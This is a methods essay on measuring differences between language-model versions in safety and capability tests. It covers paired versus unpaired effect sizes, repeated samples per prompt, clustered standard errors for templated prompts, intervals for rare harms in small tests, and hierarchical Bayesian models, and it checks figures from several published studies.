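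Supporters of resistant methods would still object that the tail figure depends on few responses. The worst tenth of 1,000 scores is 100 responses, and a few errors or unusual prompts among them could change the comparison. Re-grading removes the errors, but the figure is still imprecise, so it needs a confidence interval.

People mainly concerned with severe harm would have the opposite worry, that a developer could advertise the typical figure and pay less attention to the tail. They could also object that in the running example the typical figure is 0 for both versions, so it is useless for comparing them. It would be better there to report the harmful-response rate first, along with the average severity of the harmful responses if the scores are graded.

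Supporters of a single standardised index would rightly object that two figures make it harder to pool studies or choose a sample size. A test large enough to compare typical behaviour may be far too small to compare the tails. One version can also be better on one figure and worse on the other, as with A and B, so a developer using them for a release decision should specify beforehand how much deterioration in the tail is acceptable.

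## Shared prompts, repeated samples and small tests

An evaluator could count each response, each prompt, each group of related prompts or each complete run of the test as one observation. This choice can change the effect size a great deal, because an effect size divides by the spread of the scores, which differs at each level. With equal numbers of responses, the choice between pooled d, unpooled d and the converted robust index hardly matters.

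### Two versions, one set of prompts

Developers usually give both versions the same prompts, so the scores come in pairs. Suppose two versions answer the same 100 prompts on a graded scale. Their means differ by 1 point, each version's scores have a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation between the two versions' scores is 0.8, because prompts that are hard for one version are usually hard for the other. The standard deviation of the per-prompt differences is then

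√(2² + 2² − 2 × 0.8 × 2 × 2) = √1.6 = 1.26

Dividing the gap by the raw spread gives a Cohen's d of 0.50, while dividing it by the spread of the differences gives a paired d of 0.79. The contrast is larger for the robust effect size index, S, which is 0.25 when an analyst treats the responses as two independent groups and 0.79 when they analyse the differences.

S rises for two reasons. The paired analysis counts 100 prompts instead of 200 responses, which multiplies S by √2, or 1.41. It also removes the variation that the versions share, which multiplies S by 1/√(1 − 0.8), or 2.24. Doubling S converts it to the scale of d only when S is unpaired. Doubling the paired value would give 1.58, which isn't any version of Cohen's d.

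With equal variances, paired d equals ordinary d divided by √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between the paired scores. The two are equal when r is 0.5, and paired d is smaller when r is below 0.5. A correlation below 0.5 would explain why Zolfaghari's comparison of two Llama models gave a paired d of 0.225 when the ordinary d was 0.27.

Paired d measures how consistent the change is from prompt to prompt. If every prompt's score rose by exactly 0.01 points, paired d would be infinite, even though the change is too small to matter. Ordinary d therefore describes the size of a change better, while paired d is the right one to use when planning how many prompts to run. In the example, an 80% chance of detecting the gap requires about 63 prompts per version if each version gets its own prompts, but only about 13 if the versions share them, by the same large-sample formula.

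Pairing helps less with rare harms. In the running example, suppose the new version's 40 harmful responses all come from prompts to which the old version also responded harmfully. The correlation is then 0.55, the highest these rates allow, and paired d is 0.29. If none of them do, paired d is 0.20. Cohen's d is 0.30 in both cases. Readers cannot tell these cases apart from the two rates alone, so a report should also give the number of prompts to which only the old version responded harmfully and the number to which only the new version did.

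Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged evaluators to analyse per-question differences, which he called a "free" reduction in variance. His worked example understates the benefit. With a variance of 1/12 for each model's scores and a correlation of 0.5, he calculates that the variance falls by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but his formula gives 1/12, a reduction of half. Because of this error, he calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, when the correct figure is 727. His advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions is therefore somewhat stricter than his assumptions require.

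### Several samples per prompt

A language model can answer the same prompt many times, and its answers differ. The variance of single responses therefore has two parts. Between-prompt variance reflects differences in the prompts' expected scores, and within-prompt variance reflects differences among a model's answers to one prompt. Averaging K answers per prompt leaves the first part alone and divides the second by K:

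d from prompt averages = gap / √(between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance / K)

The table uses a gap of 1, a between-prompt variance of 1 and a within-prompt variance of 3. For paired d, it also assumes that the prompts' expected scores correlate at 0.8 between the versions.

| Samples per prompt | d from prompt averages | Paired d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
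| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.58 |

Taking ten samples per prompt raises the effect size from 0.50 to 0.88, or from medium to large by Cohen's labels, although neither model has changed. Two teams could test the same models on the same prompts and report these different values because one had the budget for more samples.

An evaluator can avoid this by always dividing by the spread of single responses. With ten samples, the prompt averages have a variance of 1.3. Subtracting 3/10 recovers the between-prompt variance of 1. Adding the full within-prompt variance of 3 gives 4, so d is 0.50 again. The extra samples make the estimate more precise without changing what it estimates. An evaluator more interested in how prompts differ could divide by the between-prompt spread alone and report 1.00, as long as they state that choice in the report.

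Treating the ten answers to each prompt as separate observations also gives a d of 0.50, but it makes the usual standard errors too small. With 100 prompts, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.063 for one version's mean. The correct value is 0.114, because ten answers to one prompt carry less information than one answer to each of ten prompts.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers and found that the within-prompt part of the variance usually exceeded the between-prompt part in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models that each answer once must differ by about 11 percentage points for an unpaired test to find a significant difference. Pairing alone or averaging repeated answers alone lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2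 and 4.

In another of Wang's examples, two training runs started from the same checkpoint and were tested on the same 500 software tasks. The paired z statistic was 1.7 with one answer per task and 3.5 after averaging over five successive checkpoints. Dividing each by √500 gives paired effects of about 0.08 and 0.16, so averaging doubled the effect size.

Wang also offers a rule of thumb that, on tests with one answer per question, the variance of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the variance of one model's scores. If the two models' variances are equal, this implies a correlation of 0.5, at which paired and ordinary d are equal. Choosing between them may therefore matter little for single answers but a lot for averages. Wang studied only correctness, and safety scores could behave differently.

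Sampling temperature controls how random a model's answers are. Miller advises against setting it to zero to remove within-prompt variance. In his example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every other chance becomes 0, which triples the between-question variance from 1/12 to 1/4. The distortion can be worse in a safety test, because a prompt that draws a harmful response 10% of the time may draw none at temperature zero.

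### Longitudinal and cross-sectional versions of the robust index

Medical researchers face the same problem when they measure patients more than once. For these studies, the RESI package calculates two effect sizes from generalised estimating equations, which are regressions that allow for correlation among measurements of the same person. Jones and colleagues describe a longitudinal S, which is the effect given the study's actual sampling design, and a cross-sectional S, which is the effect researchers would have found with one measurement per person.

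In a safety test, each prompt corresponds to a person and each response to a visit. For the 100 shared prompts with a correlation of 0.8, the longitudinal S would be 0.79 and the cross-sectional S 0.25. For the repeated-sampling example with ten answers per prompt, they would be 1.00 and 0.25. Doubling the cross-sectional value gives 0.50 in both cases, the same as ordinary d. The cross-sectional version is therefore suited to describing the models, and the longitudinal version to planning another test with the same design.

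In *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) show how much study design can affect S. They analysed 77,695 brain scans from 63 studies, using the number of participants, not scans, as n. After adjustment for the ages studied, S for the link between age and grey matter averaged 0.39 in longitudinal studies and 0.08 in cross-sectional ones. In one dataset, a second scan per person raised S by 156%, and further scans added little. Repeated scans didn't raise S for sex, because each person's sex was the same at every scan. In a safety test, pairing results by prompt therefore helps when comparing model versions, which can all be run on the same prompt, but not when comparing topics, because a prompt's topic is fixed.

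Repeated measurements sometimes lowered S, which Kang and colleagues traced to models that assume an effect is the same between people as within them. A safety comparison could have the same problem if the new version answered mostly harder prompts than the old one, because the regression would mix differences between prompts with differences between versions. Giving every prompt to both versions prevents this.

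In their 2023 paper, Jones and colleagues called the software's longitudinal functions "still in development". Mixed-effects models are a common alternative and give each prompt its own baseline, but the package then provided only a longitudinal estimate for them, with no confidence interval.

### A Cohen's d of 10.98

*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, which tests capability rather than safety, reports a d of 10.98, probably because it uses the wrong unit of observation. Llama 3.1 8B sorted 200 news articles into four categories and got 52.5% right without worked examples. The researchers attributed the large d to near-zero variance in those results, but if each article is scored as right or wrong, the variance is 0.249, close to the maximum of 0.25.

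The paper's formula for d uses the variance of "instance-level" scores, meaning one score per article. If the published scores are treated as shares of correct answers, the effects are much smaller than the published ones, as the table shows. This is only an approximation, because the published scores are F1 scores, an average that balances missed articles against false matches.

| Model | Score without and with examples | Reported d | d with articles as observations | Ratio |
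|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525, 0.866 | 10.98 | 0.80 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845, 0.897 | 2.14 | 0.16 | 13.7 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886, 0.922 | 1.70 | 0.12 | 13.8 |

All three ratios are close to √200 (14.1), which is what we would expect if the researchers had divided by the standard error of the whole test's score instead of the standard deviation of single articles. The published figure for Llama implies a divisor of 0.031, and the paper's confidence intervals imply standard errors of about 0.033 and 0.023.

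The significance tests support the same conclusion. With 200 articles per condition, a true d of 1.70 would give a z statistic of about 17, yet the paper reports a p-value of 0.23 for Gemini. A figure calculated from standard errors measures the strength of the evidence, which an effect size should leave out, so it grows with the number of articles. With 800 articles per condition and the same distribution of scores, 10.98 would become about 22.

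A d of 0.80 is still large by Cohen's labels, and Llama clearly did much better with examples. The d of 4.37 for GPT-4o's silent update also used a coarse unit, a whole run of the experiment, so Cohen's thresholds, which are for differences between individuals, can't be used to judge it.

### Changes that cancel out

An effect size based on averages can be tiny even when results on many individual prompts change a great deal. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, sampling ten answers per question. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6% between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and from 44.9% to 47.7% between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. If each answer is treated as one observation, d is about 0.03 for the first gain and 0.06 for the second.

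Cacioli borrowed the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where it helps therapists judge whether one patient has really improved:

index = change in a question's share of correct answers / standard error of that change

An index beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as reliable change. By this rule, 79% of the questions showed no reliable change for Llama and 72% showed none for Qwen. Many couldn't show any, because 52% of questions for Llama and 67% for Qwen were always right or always wrong in both versions. Among the questions that did change, the median change was 50 percentage points for Llama and 90 for Qwen, and gains and losses were almost equally common.

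The index probably counts too many changes as reliable. Cacioli used a single standard error for all the questions in each pair of models, so for Llama any change of two or more answers out of ten counted as reliable. But answers vary most when a model is right about half the time. If a question's true success rate were 50% in both versions, the number of correct answers would differ by two or more in about half of comparisons by chance alone.

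The paper's check against chance doesn't resolve this. Its cut-offs assume that the questions already flagged changed in random directions, so the check can show that gains outnumber losses but not that either is real. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of Llama questions with room to change that did so, 62.1% in the text and 44.7% in a table. Cacioli's broader finding is better supported for Qwen, because a question almost never goes from one correct answer in ten to all ten by chance.

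A single answer per question is a poor guide to which questions changed. When Llama gave one answer at temperature zero, the comparison missed 179 of the 425 questions flagged by the index. It flagged 329 questions in total, 83 of which were unchanged according to the index. Those 83 are 25% of the flagged questions and about 5% of the unchanged ones, although the abstract describes them as 25% of unchanged questions.

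In a safety evaluation, the same pattern would mean that a new version had stopped responding harmfully to some prompts and started doing so for others, with little change in the overall rate. Listing the prompts that moved in each direction would reveal this. Ten answers per prompt are too few to detect rare harms reliably. Even if all ten are harmless, the true rate of harmful responses to that prompt could be as high as 26%.

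### Prompts that share a source

Test designers often produce many prompts from a few originals, for instance by paraphrasing a request or inserting different topics into one jailbreak template. A model that resists one variant will probably resist the others, so 100 variants of ten requests are worth far less than 100 separate requests. The standard remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for each pair of scores from the same group:

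clustered standard error = √[usual standard error² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

Here s̄ is the mean score, and the sum covers every pair of different prompts in the same group, counted in both orders. If scores within a group tend to lie on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. To compare two versions, an analyst applies the formula to the per-prompt differences. Grouping then affects the standard error only if the gap between versions varies from group to group, because pairing removes any difficulty that both versions share.

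When Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models, the standard error tripled on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage. It rose by 88% on a set of maths problems translated into several languages, and by only 10% on another reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. The study therefore resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when it calculates uncertainty. The Python library *evalci* (2026) carries out paired and clustered comparisons.

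When prompts are grouped, Cohen's d stays about the same but its confidence interval widens. S itself can change, because it is calculated from the test statistic, which depends on the standard error. Suppose an analyst ignores the groups and gets an S of 0.50 from 100 paired differences. If the prompts come from ten templates and differences from the same template have a correlation of 0.74, the correct standard error is 2.77 times as large as the analyst's estimate. S then becomes 0.18 if n counts prompts and 0.57 if n counts templates. A report that gives S should therefore state what n counts.

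Clustered methods need enough groups to work. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used school maths templates that each have many variants. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across repeated draws. When the 100 problems came from ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, still below the intended 95%.

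Having too few groups was a more serious problem on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks. When all 40 tasks in a test came from two code repositories, resampling whole repositories gave intervals that contained the true score 53% of the time. With one repository, the intervals never contained the true score because every resample had the same tasks.

Qiu instead measured the correlation within groups on other data, such as a pilot or earlier models' results, and widened the ordinary interval by

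√[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of problems per group and ρ is the correlation. With ρ = 0.74 and ten problems per template, the factor is 2.77. In the tests with fewer sources, this brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for the maths problems and to about 95% for the software tasks. A developer that has run the same safety test on earlier versions already has the data to do this, although the correlation it needs is the one for differences between versions.

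The correction worked less well for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage was only 76% with ten templates. Safety evaluators often want a similar quantity, the chance that a persistent attacker gets at least one harmful response, and a correction for average scores may not work as well for it.

### When a test has few prompts

Intervals built from most of these standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent scores roughly follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Clustered intervals also contained the true rate too rarely in small tests.

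The problem is much worse than that average suggests when harms are rare. If a model gives harmful responses to 1% of prompts, a test of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of finding none. The estimated variance is then 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, so coverage is only about 63%. A bootstrap fails in the same way, because resampling 100 harmless responses always gives 100 harmless responses.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals, which are designed for proportions, or Bayesian intervals. For no harmful responses in 100, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%, and a Bayesian interval that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand runs from 0.03% to 3.6%. Both are easy to calculate, and both show that a perfect score on 100 prompts doesn't rule out a harm that occurs once in 30 responses. Cohen's d can't be calculated when neither version gives a harmful response, because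 it becomes 0/0.

Pairing doesn't make a very small test informative either. Suppose the old version responds harmfully to 3 of 25 prompts and the new version to only one of those three. Only two prompts changed, both for the better. If each were equally likely to change in either direction, both would change in the same direction half the time, so the result is almost no evidence of improvement.

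### A model with several levels

Safety prompts can belong to more than one group. If a developer combines 40 harmful requests with 25 jailbreak templates, each prompt shares its request with some prompts and its template with others. The developer may also sample several answers to each prompt. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute framework that puts every source of variation in such data into one statistical model instead of correcting the standard error afterwards.

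For yes-or-no scores, the model predicts the log-odds of each outcome from the model version and from effects for the item, the subject area and any other grouping. It assumes that the effects at each level come from a common distribution and estimates that distribution's spread. As a result, estimates based on little data move towards the overall average, which is called partial pooling. With the variances from the repeated-sampling example, if a prompt's answers average 2 points above the overall mean, the model would estimate the prompt's true position as 1.5 points above the mean after ten answers, but only 0.5 after one.

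Luettgau and colleagues intend the framework partly for tests with fewer than 20 data points, which are common when a single agent task costs hundreds of dollars. The analysis produces a posterior distribution, the range of plausible parameter values given the data and the analyst's starting assumptions. An evaluator can use it to calculate an interval for the difference in harmful-response rates, or the probability that the new version exceeds a safety limit. The analysis also separates variance between prompts from variance within them, so the number of samples per prompt needn't change the effect size.

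The framework takes more work than a t-test because analysts must choose prior distributions, fit the model by simulation and check that the simulation has converged. The prior matters most in small tests, where the framework is also most attractive. With only two or three templates, the data contain little information about how much templates differ, so the prior largely determines the width of the interval. Analysts can take that information from earlier tests, as Qiu did, and should refit the model with another reasonable prior to see whether the comparison between versions changes.
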